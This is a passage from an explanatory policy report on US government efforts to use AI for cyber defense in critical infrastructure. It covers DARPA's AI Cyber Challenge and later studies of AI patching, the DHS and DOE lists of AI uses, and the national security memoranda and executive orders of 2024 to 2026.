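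The models also improved between the two tests. The products in CISA's pilot were on the market by the end of 2023. The contest finalists could use 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which were much better at reading and writing code. Nobody ran the 2023 products on DARPA's tasks or the contest systems on CISA's, so no one can tell how much of the difference came from the models rather than the software around them.

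DARPA's setting was also much tidier than a live network. The competing systems received complete source code, instructions for building it, and ready-made test programs for feeding in inputs. DARPA included five tasks without test programs but did not score them. Nearly every planted flaw also produced a visible failure. On a federal network, the weak point may be a guessable password or an account with too much access. Neither makes a program crash, so an AI system has no equally simple way to prove that its finding is right. CISA's analysts were dealing with a wider range of problems, under worse conditions, than the one kind of flaw the contest showed AI could handle under good conditions.

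Both tests are out of date as measures of what AI can do. General models from 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, are far better at finding and repairing flaws. They have also weakened the case for elaborate purpose-built systems, at least for repairs. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), from the group behind the fourth-placed contest entry, compared four ways of building an AI patching system and found that general-purpose coding agents did best overall. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test of ten combinations of agents and models on 63 crashes from the final. According to a summary on a programming blog, *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (2026), the best combination patched about 71% correctly, and moving to a newer model helped more than changing the agent software.

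Checking the repairs remains difficult. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 patching agents, including those of the top three contest teams. The strongest agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of cases, but the success rate fell to about half when the researchers also tried other inputs that exploited the same flaw and checked that the program still behaved normally. The researchers deliberately chose flaws whose cause lay some distance from the crash, so the rate for everyday flaws may be higher.

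One example from the study shows how a repair can pass the basic test and still fail. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, a mistake in one component caused a crash in another. An agent added a check where the crash happened. The original input no longer crashed the program, but a similar one still did, and some programs could now produce wrong answers without warning.

### What became of the contest systems

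All seven finalists released their systems for anyone to use, as the rules required. More than six months later, Chin and colleagues found them "largely unusable outside their original teams". The main reason was that the teams had written them for the contest's cloud service, which the organizers had since shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 cloud machines. Users also could not easily combine the best parts of several systems, such as one team's fuzzer and another's patching agents.

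That verdict is slightly too harsh. Trail of Bits had released a version of Buttercup that runs on an ordinary laptop, and three other teams had published either a standalone version or instructions for running their systems locally. Chin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Team Atlanta's entry, were also introducing their own solution, OSS-CRS, which lets different contest systems run on one machine and share results. They adapted the winning system to it and found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight open-source projects.

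OpenSSF took on OSS-CRS as a project in April 2026. Diecks (2026) wrote in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the foundation would help people check reports and patches before they reach a project's maintainers. A manual review by the OSS-CRS team showed the need for this, finding that 20–40% of 630 AI-written patches were wrong even though they had passed every automated check.

The former contestants have found many more real flaws since the final. DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to teams that used their systems on important software, up to $10,000 per project. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The team behind FuzzingBrain, which placed fourth, later reported 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of these and fixed 36, according to Woeste. These results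 are better evidence of practical value than the contest score, because the flaws were real and maintainers judged them worth fixing.

Infrastructure operators have been much slower to use the systems. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators did not understand how the technology would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and some wanted to try it but could not get permission. In the most successful project so far, Trail of Bits and the US health department look for flaws in medical devices.

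Even there, Trail of Bits had to build a new system instead of simply reusing its contest entry. The software inside a medical device usually comes as machine code, without the readable source code that DARPA had supplied, and machine code is harder for language models to analyze. Much industrial equipment has the same problem.

Carney expects infrastructure to benefit anyway, because manufacturers build open-source packages into their devices and the contestants are already repairing those packages. But the manufacturers still have to add the repaired packages to their products. Many operators also struggle to test updates on their customized equipment, and they cannot update some of it at all.

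## US lists of AI uses inside power, water and other infrastructure

CISA's roadmap, inventory and pilot dealt mostly with the government's own networks. In 2024, DHS and the Department of Energy listed current and possible uses of AI inside power companies, water utilities and other providers of essential services. Most of these uses help run a service, and only a few defend it against attack. Most of the AI is purpose-built, and language models have a minor role handling text.

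### How DHS arrived at 150 uses

Each infrastructure sector has a lead federal agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency for water and the Department of Energy for power. Executive Order 14110 required these agencies to report on the risks of AI in their sectors by January 29, 2024. CISA, which leads several sectors itself, including dams and chemical plants, gave the other agencies a template that had space for uses of AI as well as risks. Nine departments and agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one more for elections, according to a December 2024 GAO audit. CISA then sorted the uses from all 17 into ten categories.

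DHS published the results on April 26, 2024, in its voluntary safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. The list of uses was background to the guidelines' advice, which is mainly about controlling the dangers of AI. The guidelines divide these dangers into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install AI.

The table below uses the counts and most of the examples in GAO's audit. The last column shows which categories could include defensive work.

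| Category | Uses | Typical task | Defensive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational awareness | 22 | Giving staff a clearer picture of operations | Sometimes |
| Performance optimization | 22 | Making a supply chain more efficient | Rarely |
| Automation of operations | 21 | Entering data | Rarely |
| Event detection | 19 | Noticing an unusual heart rate | Sometimes |
| Forecasting | 16 | Projecting sales | Sometimes |
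| Research and development | 14 | Developing new products | Rarely |
| Systems planning | 14 | Designing computer networks | Rarely |
| Customer service automation | 10 | Answering common questions | No |
| Modeling and simulation | 7 | Simulating car traffic | Sometimes |
| Physical security | 5 | Running surveillance systems | Yes |

Physical security is the only category that is defensive by definition, and it is also the smallest, with about 3% of the uses. Adding all of event detection would raise that share to 16%, but event detection includes heart monitors as well as intruder alarms. None of the ten categories is specifically for cyber defense or for finding and fixing software flaws. The guidelines mention cyber defense only as one of several long-standing problems AI might help with, along with logistics and quality control.

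The DHS categories describe what a system does, so the published totals don't show how much of the AI was installed for defense. At a water utility, for example, one event detector might detect both a pump wearing out and an intruder changing the chlorine dose. DHS would count it once, under event detection, whether the utility installed it for maintenance or for security.

### Weaknesses in the count

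The totals show how often agencies named a type of use, which may be very different from how often companies had adopted it. The assessments could include potential uses as well as actual ones, so a tool running in hundreds of hospitals and an untried idea could each add one to the total. Performance optimization ties for first place in the table, but the guidelines report "relatively lower levels of current AI adoption" for optimization, forecasting, modeling and simulation, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. Agencies said that companies had mainly added AI to work that was already partly automated, and that more complex uses would come later.

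Of the 18 councils that represent companies in the infrastructure sectors, 17 told GAO that their lead agency had asked for their views on the risks of AI. But the lead agencies said they had little data on how companies in their sectors used AI.

GAO found that all 17 assessments listed uses of AI and 16 listed ways to reduce the risks. None measured how serious the risks were, because that requires estimating both the harm and its likelihood, and only one assessment covered likelihood. None fully matched its precautions to particular risks either. One said there were multiple strategies for keeping a network reliable but did not name any.

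These gaps make the list less useful to an operator. A water utility considering an AI controller for its pumps needs to know how often such controllers fail as well as what they can do. The agencies blamed the gaps on the 90-day deadline and a lack of data, while GAO also blamed DHS's template, which left out likelihood. CISA issued a better template in August 2024, but it still did not fully cover likelihood.

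### The DHS roadmap had no pilot inside infrastructure

DHS published a department-wide AI roadmap on March 18, 2024, highlighting three pilots. Investigators would use a language model to improve summaries in drug and child exploitation cases, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency would use generative AI to help communities plan for hazards, according to Akin Gump's *DHS Unveils Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024). The third would use AI to train immigration officers, CDO Magazine reported.

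None of the three was about cyber defense. The emergency agency's pilot came closest to protecting infrastructure, since a hazard plan might lead a town to move a pumping station out of a flood zone, but the AI was only meant to help write the plan.

In the roadmap, DHS also promised to pilot AI for detecting software vulnerabilities, according to AFCEA's *DHS Releases AI Roadmap for 2024*. This appears to be the pilot that Executive Order 14110 required. CISA ran that pilot for DHS, and it covered government systems. The roadmap otherwise discussed infrastructure mainly as something AI could harm. DHS warned that attackers could disrupt networked industrial systems and assigned CISA to recommend precautions.

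### The Department of Energy's lists

The Department of Energy released a summary of its own sector assessment, *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024), and a companion report, *AI for Energy*, on April 29, 2024. According to Utility Dive, *AI for Energy* named four priority areas for AI in the electricity system: grid planning, permitting and siting, operations and reliability, and resilience. Only the last two relate closely to defense, and both also cover ordinary problems such as storms and worn-out equipment.

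The assessment sorted the risks into four broad groups, including attacks on AI systems and unintentional failures of AI models. An attacker might feed false meter readings to a model that predicts demand, making its prediction too low. The same model might also underestimate demand during a heat wave because its training data included no week that hot. The grid operator ends up short of power either way, but protecting the data would help against the attacker, while testing the model on rare weather would help with the heat wave.

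Idaho National Laboratory, a Department of Energy lab, produced a more detailed list in September 2025. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) covers transmission and distribution, meaning the high-voltage lines and the local wires that bring power to customers. Its table lists 13 kinds of use, most with examples of commercial products.

Only one of the 13 uses is specifically for cybersecurity. It is monitoring the traffic between industrial control systems for signs of an attack, and its description does not mention finding or repairing software flaws. Three others (locating faults, managing outages and watching for wildfires) help limit outages caused by storms or sabotage. Most of the rest are for running the grid or the business, such as scheduling batteries or bidding in energy markets. The product names show that companies were selling AI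 for these purposes, but not how well it worked.

### A worked example: forecasting tomorrow's demand

Forecasting is one of the more established uses of AI on the grid. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and some power plants need hours to start, so the operator has to estimate demand a day ahead. For example, it might need to estimate how much electricity its customers will use at 6 p.m. tomorrow, during a heat wave.

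Engineers train a purpose-built model on several years of hourly demand, the weather on those days, the calendar and tomorrow's weather forecast. One common choice is a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network that processes a series of values in order and retains information from earlier ones. It might learn that demand is higher on the third hot day in a row than on the first, because buildings have not cooled down overnight. Stewart and colleagues report that machine-learning models now often beat the older statistical methods, because they can capture relationships that are not straight lines.

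The model predicts 50,000 megawatts. Control room staff then decide which plants to start and how much spare capacity, or "reserve", to keep ready. Here they arrange for 50,000 megawatts plus a reserve of 2,000. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, likewise describes machine learning as support for operators' decisions, with people acting on its recommendations.

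Underestimating demand can cost far more than overestimating it. If demand turns out to be 48,500 megawatts, the operator has arranged 1,500 megawatts too many. At an assumed $30 per megawatt-hour for four hours, that wastes 1,500 × 4 × $30 = $180,000. If demand is instead 53,000 megawatts, the grid is 1,000 megawatts short even with the whole reserve in use, and the operator has to cut off some customers if neighboring grids can't help. In an hour, those customers go without 1,000 megawatt-hours. If each megawatt-hour lost costs homes and businesses $10,000, the loss is $10 million, more than 50 times the cost of the first error, although the second error is only twice as large.

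Grid operators need to know how uncertain a forecast is, as well as the most likely figure. In September 2024, six grid operators from five countries, including the Texas and California operators, compared their uses of AI. Most were exploring machine learning for forecasting and setting reserves, according to the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). AEMO has developed its own "Forecast Uncertainty Measure".

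Data centers are making electricity demand harder to forecast. Their demand depends on how much computing their customers want, as Stewart and colleagues point out, so it doesn't follow the weather or the time of day. A model trained on decades of demand driven by air conditioning may completely miss the demand from a large new data center.

Entergy Louisiana, a power company, uses AI to predict from smart meter data which transformers are about to fail, so that crews can replace them first. This is closer to defense than demand forecasting, which mainly helps to run a grid. Stewart and colleagues write that the system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes without power.

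Those figures are weak evidence of the AI's benefit, because any count of prevented outages is an estimate. This one also includes outages that the system avoided by automatically rerouting power, some of which ordinary automation can do without predicting anything. The benefit may well be real, but it is protection against aging equipment and is little evidence of how the system would cope with a deliberate attack.

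### Where language models come in

Most uses that agencies reported to DHS involved "predictive AI", models that estimate or classify something from past data. Industrial Cyber reported that, according to the guidelines, generative AI "may shift that dynamic" in later assessments.

Generative AI was available by the time of the Idaho list, but Stewart and colleagues found it mainly in business applications, such as answering customers' questions and drafting manuals. For detecting faults and forecasting demand, they describe purpose-built models such as decision trees and neural networks. One reason is that a grid must stay within strict physical limits. US grids run at 60 hertz and keep voltage within about 5% of its normal level, and a model that ignores these limits may recommend something dangerous. Some designs therefore use a neural network to propose an action and conventional software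 to check it against the laws of physics.

Language models have come closest to control-room use in jobs that involve a lot of reading. California's grid operator is testing an assistant called Genie for planned and unplanned outages. The operator's staff normally search free-text reports by hand, often under time pressure. Genie picks out the important details, compares them with maps, sensor readings and weather data, and gives staff a plain-language explanation. It combines generative AI with other machine learning and fixed rules. Southern California Edison has a chatbot that searches its telecommunications manuals and network data so engineers can troubleshoot faults faster.

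Researchers have tried a similar division of labor for cyber defense. In one design, a small purpose-built model monitors for attacks on automatic generation control, the system that continually adjusts power plants' output to keep the grid's frequency steady. A language model then explains any alarm to the operator. A wrong explanation doesn't stop the alarm from going off, but it may send the operator looking in the wrong place.

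These jobs need a model that reads and summarizes reliably, which is much easier than finding unknown flaws in software. Stewart and colleagues worry more about data security and unchecked answers. They want a utility's grid data to stay on secure servers and call for strict validation of technical advice, since a wrong answer could have serious consequences.

### What still stood in 2026

CISA's main AI page still listed the DHS guidelines in September 2025, eight months after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had prompted them. But the revocation ended the order's requirement for annual sector assessments, which would have kept the list of uses current.

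DHS has also delayed the changes GAO asked for. In December 2024 the department agreed to add likelihood and level of risk to its guidance by March 31, 2025. It then paused the work under a March 2025 executive order that led to a review of federal infrastructure policy. By February 2026 the expected completion date had slipped two years, to March 31, 2027, according to GAO's follow-up.

In November 2024, before the change of president, DHS also issued a framework for making AI safe in infrastructure. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it sets out voluntary responsibilities for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It covers tasks such as securing computing environments and monitoring how AI performs, so it complements the 2024 list of uses.

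The Department of Energy has gone further toward defense. Its current program, AI-FORTS, has three parts that closely match NIST's "Thwart", "Defend" and "Secure". The defensive part, "Secure With AI", lists seven aims in the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*:

- detecting threats
- "threat hunting", or searching for intruders that existing alarms have missed
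- giving operators a better view of their industrial equipment
- spotting anomalies
- helping staff decide how to respond to an attack
- automating security assessments
- keeping energy systems running while an intruder is still inside them

This list is much closer to a defender's work than the ten DHS categories are. Four of the seven aims are about detection, one is about response, and the last is about keeping services running, which CISA's 2024 inventory left out. Automated assessments might find software flaws, but none of the aims is to fix them. The department mentions language models only as tools for attackers and does not specify what kind of AI defenders should use.

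The department still plans to develop most of these capabilities with its laboratories and utilities, but it has finished a tool for another part of the program, protecting AI itself. In April 2026 it launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Utilities and their suppliers can upload an AI model and test it against simulated attacks. The operator in the forecasting example could use these tests to see how far manipulated data would push the model's prediction from 50,000 megawatts, and to compare the model with a rival before choosing one.

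## The October 2024 National Security Memorandum and the US directives of 2025

CISA, DHS and the Department of Energy mostly wrote about "AI" without choosing between purpose-built tools and general models. President Biden's White House took a position on that choice in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which he signed on October 24, 2024. The memorandum, which Executive Order 14110 had called for, applied to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments that run national security systems, but did not bind power companies or water utilities.

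President Trump left NSM-25 in force until June 2026. In 2025, however, he canceled two orders from Biden's last week in office that would have applied AI to cyber defense, one of them in the energy sector.

### The case for shared general models

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases its argument on a change in how people build AI. According to section 1(d), the latest systems depend on huge concentrations of computing power and expertise, much of it in private companies. Large language models are the clearest example, but the White House meant a wider class of systems that were becoming more general-purpose.

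The White House wrote in Section 1(e) that AI might "continue to become more powerful and general-purpose", because algorithms and chips were improving, companies were willing to invest heavily, and training data was growing, with little sign of a slowdown. It acknowledged that nobody can predict technology with certainty, but said agencies would need different equipment, skills and working methods from those that suited earlier kinds of AI.

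Section 1(g) applies this to the government's own tools. Agencies had been using "individual bespoke tools" for many functions, and the White House argued that systems relying at least partly on "a shared, multi-purpose AI capability" might perform many of them better in future.

Suppose ten agencies each defend their networks with four purpose-built tools, which sort suspicious emails, classify malicious code, translate posts from foreign hacking forums and flag unusual logins. Together they have 40 tools to buy, secure and update. One general model could handle the emails, code and translation for all ten, since those jobs are mostly reading, and any improvement to the model would reach every agency at once. The login detectors would probably stay, because they have to check millions of events using little computing power for each. The words "at least in part" allow this kind of mix.

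Section 4.1 of the memorandum required the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to write guidance on jointly developing and buying general-purpose AI, so that several agencies could share it while still controlling their sensitive data. The stated aim was to benefit from the "generality and economies of scale offered by frontier AI models". Section 1(g) states that sharing will work only if agencies also reorganize themselves and their information systems. For example, a shared model can't compare two agencies' records of an attack if the agencies aren't allowed to show each other those records.

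The memorandum took an explicit position on the choice between purpose-built and general AI, but some readers overstated it. Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024) wrote in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* that the changes included "ending the use" of bespoke tools. The memorandum says only that shared systems "may" do better for "many functions", and it does not tell any agency to retire a tool that works.

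The memorandum still marked a clear change of emphasis. According to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the memorandum concentrates on frontier models and mostly leaves out the more specialized AI of 2012 to 2022, such as face recognition. A companion risk management framework published the same day applied to all kinds of AI, so agencies still had rules for their purpose-built tools.

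The White House based its forecast that general-purpose models would outperform purpose-built ones on a trend, and cited no trial in which one had done so. CISA's pilot, completed three months earlier, had provided little support for the forecast. It has since held up well for software repairs, where general-purpose coding agents were outperforming purpose-built tools by 2026. It has less support on the grid, where utilities still rely mainly on purpose-built models.

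Sharing a model also concentrates risk. If an attacker learns to hide malicious code from the model that all ten agencies use, all ten may miss the attack. Ten different classifiers might each be weaker, but the same disguise would be less likely to work against all of them. The memorandum partly addressed this risk by giving the NSA's director 150 days to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems.

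### What the memorandum ordered on cybersecurity

Most of the memorandum's cyber orders dealt with dangers posed by AI models or dangers to them. They fit NIST's later categories of "Thwart" and "Secure" better than "Defend".

The firmest order required the NSA, through its AI Security Center, to develop the ability to run fast, systematic classified tests of how well models can "detect, generate, and/or exacerbate offensive cyber threats". The deadline was 120 days, or February 21, 2025. Under the next sentence of the order, the tests should measure how far a misused model could speed up attacks, although the word "detect" suggests a defensive skill.

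The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, had a similar unclassified task and was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, covering cyberattacks as well as biological and chemical weapons. Both bodies would test general models for their potential use as weapons rather than their usefulness to defenders.

The memorandum directed the Pentagon, CISA, the FBI and the NSA to publish unclassified guidance, "where appropriate", on known vulnerabilities in AI systems, how to avoid, detect and reduce them, and the risks of building AI into other software. The guidance had to cover AI in critical infrastructure, which made this the order most likely to help a private operator. A water utility, for example, could use it to ask a supplier whether an outsider could tamper with the data behind its pump monitor. The order had no deadline. In December 2025, the NSA,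 CISA and foreign partners published advice on AI in operational technology that covers some of the same topics, though the memorandum may not have prompted it.

Several agencies also had to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness. The White House suggested interpretability, the study of how a model's inner workings produce its answers, and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system behaves as specified. Both could help defenders. For example, engineers might use formal methods to prove that a pump controller never lets the pressure exceed a safe limit, whatever commands it receives. But the memorandum mentions them as ways to make AI more trustworthy, and the research "may include" them, so no agency had to fund either.

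### Biosecurity got a list and cyber defense did not

For biology, the White House was much more specific about what defenders should build. Section 3.3(g)(ii) gave the Pentagon, the health, energy and homeland security departments, the National Science Foundation and other agencies developing biological or chemical AI 240 days to support work on five things:

- tools for screening biological and chemical research done on computers
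- algorithms for screening orders for synthetic DNA and similar molecules
- "high-assurance" software for new biotechnologies, meaning software with unusually strong evidence that it works as intended
- screening of complete orders or data streams from cloud labs and biofoundries, which run experiments or build organisms for remote customers
- ways to reduce the harm, such as medical countermeasures

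The list is concrete. From the DNA item, for example, an official can tell what to build, who would use it and at what point it would stop an attack. Companies that make DNA to order would use software to compare each order with the sequences of dangerous viruses before shipping it.

The biosecurity order gave agencies five projects to choose from, but the public text names no defensive cyber use in comparable detail. An equivalent cyber item might have asked for a tool that checks updates to power-plant controllers for hidden malicious code before an operator installs them. The closest item to an order for secure software is the high-assurance one, which covers biotechnology. The biosecurity order was itself fairly soft, since agencies only had to "support efforts", and only "as appropriate".

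The memorandum directs the Department of Energy to evaluate, in a pilot project, the performance and efficiency of "federated" AI for training and running large models. In federated AI, computing and data stay spread across several sites. The instructions for the pilot don't mention cybersecurity, but the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that it could improve both cyber defense and cyberattack. That is possible, since power companies might one day train a shared detector without giving one another their network records.

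The missing list may be in the memorandum's classified annex, which covers "additional sensitive national security issues", including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. The memorandum requires agencies to report on their taskings in the annex, so the annex contains orders as well as background. Some of those orders may concern cyber defense. Another public order may also have seemed unnecessary because Executive Order 14110 had already directed the Pentagon to try using AI on flaws in national security systems.

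### Analysts' objections

Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research center, thought the memorandum emphasized frontier models too heavily. He wrote that their uses in military decision-making and logistics were largely unproven. The memorandum did not cover smaller models or "edge" computing, in which AI runs on the device itself.

Bresnick had drones and other military hardware in mind when he raised edge computing, but his point also applies to a power plant, where a detector that runs on site keeps working if the outside connection fails. Frontier models have since succeeded at finding software flaws, which shows that they had at least one important use. That answers part of his objection, but not the part about edge computing.

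Colin Shea-Blymyer, also at CSET, doubted that the US AI Safety Institute could do everything the White House wanted. The institute had full or partial responsibility for eight products due within a year, but it was short of money and staff. He also thought it was unclear how work would be divided between the institute and agencies such as the NSA. The memorandum does assign unclassified testing to the institute and classified cyber tests to the NSA, but it covers in much less detail what happens if their results conflict.

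CSIS agreed with the White House that hiring and purchasing rules were slowing agencies down, but it was skeptical about the bureaucracy, pointing out that officials had known about the problem for years and had struggled to change the rules. The White House also could not fund a large program of new computing facilities without Congress.

The American Civil Liberties Union objected that national security agencies were "left to police themselves", as Parrish and colleagues reported. The memorandum required each agency to keep an annual inventory of its "high-impact" AI, but the updates would go to the agency's head and the president's national security adviser. Outsiders can count the cyber tools in DHS's public inventory and question the entries, but they had no such list for the NSA.

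Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, responded to the more general complaint that safety rules would slow adoption. He said that clear rules would help agencies move faster because uncertainty makes them cautious. CSIS found this plausible, because officials often avoid a new tool when they don't know whether using it breaks a rule. The framework also let an agency's chief AI officer waive safeguards that would seriously obstruct critical operations.

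### Two defensive orders that Trump canceled

Biden gave the defensive orders missing from NSM-25 in Executive Order 14144, which he signed on January 16, 2025, four days before he left office. The order (Federal Register, 2025) dealt with cybersecurity generally and had one section on AI. That section opened by describing how AI could transform cyber defense by quickly identifying new vulnerabilities, detecting threats on a larger scale and automating defenders' work.

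Its most useful provision for infrastructure was a pilot in the energy sector. The Department of Energy had to launch it, with DARPA and DHS, within 180 days of the end of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The contest finished in August 2025, so the pilot would have been due by about February 2026. The department would work with private operators "as appropriate" and assess the results afterward. The pilot could include:

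- finding vulnerabilities
- managing patches automatically
- spotting and classifying unusual or malicious activity in office networks or operational technology

Such a trial might have shown how many flaws a tool finds in a power company's equipment and how many of its patches an operator would be willing to install. CISA's pilot and DARPA's contest did not answer these questions because neither took place on such equipment.

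The order also gave the Pentagon until October 13, 2025, to establish a program "to use advanced AI models for cyber defense". None of the other texts came as close to ordering a defensive use of frontier models, but the order did not define "advanced" or specify whether the models should find flaws, watch networks or do something else. Another section exempted national security systems from most of the order, so it was unclear which military networks the program would protect.

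On June 6, 2025, President Trump rewrote the AI section through Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). He kept the opening description of AI's promise almost word for word but removed the sentence saying that the government must speed up the development and use of AI. The table shows what happened to the individual orders.

| Biden's order, January 2025 | Main purpose | Kind of AI | Trump's change, June 2025 |
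|---|---|---|---|
| Try AI defenses in the energy sector | Defending with AI | Not specified | Removed |
| Start a Pentagon cyber defense program | Defending with AI | "Advanced AI models" | Removed |
| Prioritize funding for large labeled datasets | Research on cyber defense | Not specified | Removed |
| Open existing datasets to researchers | Research on cyber defense | Not specified | Kept, due November 1, 2025 |
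| Prioritize research on four AI topics | Mostly securing AI | Includes coding assistants | Removed |
| Track and share flaws in AI software | Securing AI | Any AI software | Kept, due November 1, 2025 |

A labeled dataset might contain millions of records of network traffic, each marked as harmless or as part of an attack. Engineers can use it to train a purpose-built detector or to count the attacks that any system, including a general model, misses. Opening the existing data to more researchers helps with both, but it doesn't supply records of newer attacks, which the funding might have paid for.

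Only one of the four research topics, how people and AI can best work together to analyze attacks, was about using AI for defense. The others were the security of AI coding assistants and the code they write, the design of secure AI systems, and recovery from incidents involving AI.

Trump signed his order nine days before the earliest deadline in Biden's AI section. The time limit for the energy pilot had not started to run, because DARPA's contest was still under way. The cancelled projects therefore never got beyond written orders, and their cancellation is not evidence that the tools performed badly. Trump's order kept two tasks but did not require agencies to publish any account of what they did by November 1.

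The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes the June order as part of a wider shift. Earlier administrations had tried to gather cybersecurity responsibilities in the federal government, while this order moved some to industry and dropped others. A large power company may be able to run its own trial of an AI tool, but a small rural utility probably can't, and it has the most to gain from someone else's published results.

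The Department of Energy can still pursue similar aims through its AI-FORTS program, since removing the order doesn't forbid the work. But the sector no longer has a deadline or a requirement to assess the results.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policy recommendations with less force than an executive order. The plan, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), describes AI systems as potentially "excellent defensive tools" and says that infrastructure providers can "stay ahead of emerging threats" if they keep adopting such tools. It also acknowledges that many owners of critical infrastructure have little money.

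The three recommendations that follow are all about the security of AI itself, and none would give those owners a defensive tool or the money to buy one.

The best known is a new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, which DHS would lead. Industries already have similar centers, through which companies warn one another about attacks. If a power company discovered that false sensor readings can hide faults from its AI fault detector, for example, the AI-ISAC could alert water utilities and factories that use similar products. DHS would also publish guidance for companies on fixing and responding to flaws in AI, and federal agencies would use existing channels to share the AI vulnerabilities they know about.

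The plan says that any AI used for safety-critical work should be "secure-by-design" and able to detect changes in its performance. For the utility with the pump detector, that would mean an alarm when the detector starts missing faults or when someone seems to have corrupted its training data. This is good advice for both purpose-built and general systems, and the plan does not recommend one over the other for cyber defense.

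The plan's proposals on incident response also cover AI that fails or comes under attack. NIST would help add AI to the standards and equipment of response teams, including the "fly-away kits" that specialists carry to a victim's site. CISA would revise its instructions to agencies so that their security chiefs consult their AI chiefs during an incident. These changes would help a hospital if attackers disabled its AI, but the plan does not propose using AI to find the attackers or restore the hospital's other systems.

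The plan discusses frontier models mainly as a source of danger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute, would work with developers to test these models for cyber and weapons risks. The plan's reasoning is that American models lead the world, so their abilities probably show what foreign adversaries will soon have. CAISI would also look for backdoors and other malicious behavior in foreign AI used in American infrastructure.

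The plan recommends a DARPA research program on interpretability, control of AI systems and robustness against attempts to fool them. It gives a more practical reason than NSM-25 does. Engineers often can't tell why a language model gave a particular answer, so its behavior is hard to predict and risky to rely on where lives are at stake. A grid operator would have the same worry about a model that recommends cutting power to a neighborhood.

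The plan is again more specific about biosecurity than about cyber defense. It recommends requiring every institution with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and enforcing this requirement rather than relying on voluntary promises. It has no comparable requirement for cyber defense, such as making suppliers of grid equipment check their code with AI before selling it. The two administrations agreed on little else in AI policy, but both found it easier to specify defenses against dangerous DNA orders than against flaws in equipment such as pump controllers. This may be partly because a few companies make most synthetic DNA, whereas flawed software can come from almost anywhere.

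AI-enabled cyber defense counts as "mentioned" in the plan under the definitions used for the other documents, but not as ordered, funded or tested. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) was still asking Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, what challenges agencies might face in carrying out the recommendations.

### The replacement of NSM-25 in June 2026

Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, remained in force, at least formally, for more than 16 months after Executive Order 14110 was revoked, until President Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 along with "associated guidance", which presumably includes the companion framework on risk.

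In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House said that NSM-25 imposed "ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single suppliers. The second claim fits the text of NSM-25 poorly, because the memorandum told officials to simplify buying rules so that the government would have "a wide range of AI systems" and a competitive market. However, NSM-25 did not explicitly require more than one supplier, and when many agencies share one model, they may come to depend on its maker.

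The two presidents largely agree on general models. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to national security staff "without delay", and to bring in models from several companies. If a commercial product is unsuitable for security or other reasons, agencies may customize one or build their own, and should share the result across missions where possible. The memorandum provides for purpose-built tools more clearly than NSM-25 did, but general commercial models remain the starting point.

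The government has already begun putting this approach into practice. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the same White House fact sheet. The announcement is evidence of access, but it doesn't show whether anyone is using the models to defend those networks or how well they do it.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, went further in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), writing that the new text "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. However, the memorandum holds commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. It also gave officials 90 days to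 write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, and how much protection remains depends largely on that policy.

The public text of Trump's memorandum contains orders on protecting AI companies from theft and on testing AI systems but, like Biden's, names no use of AI for defending a network. It calls for a classified annex within 90 days. Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued three days before the memorandum, tells agencies to harden government systems against AI-enabled threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

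## What allied agencies say about AI in industrial control systems

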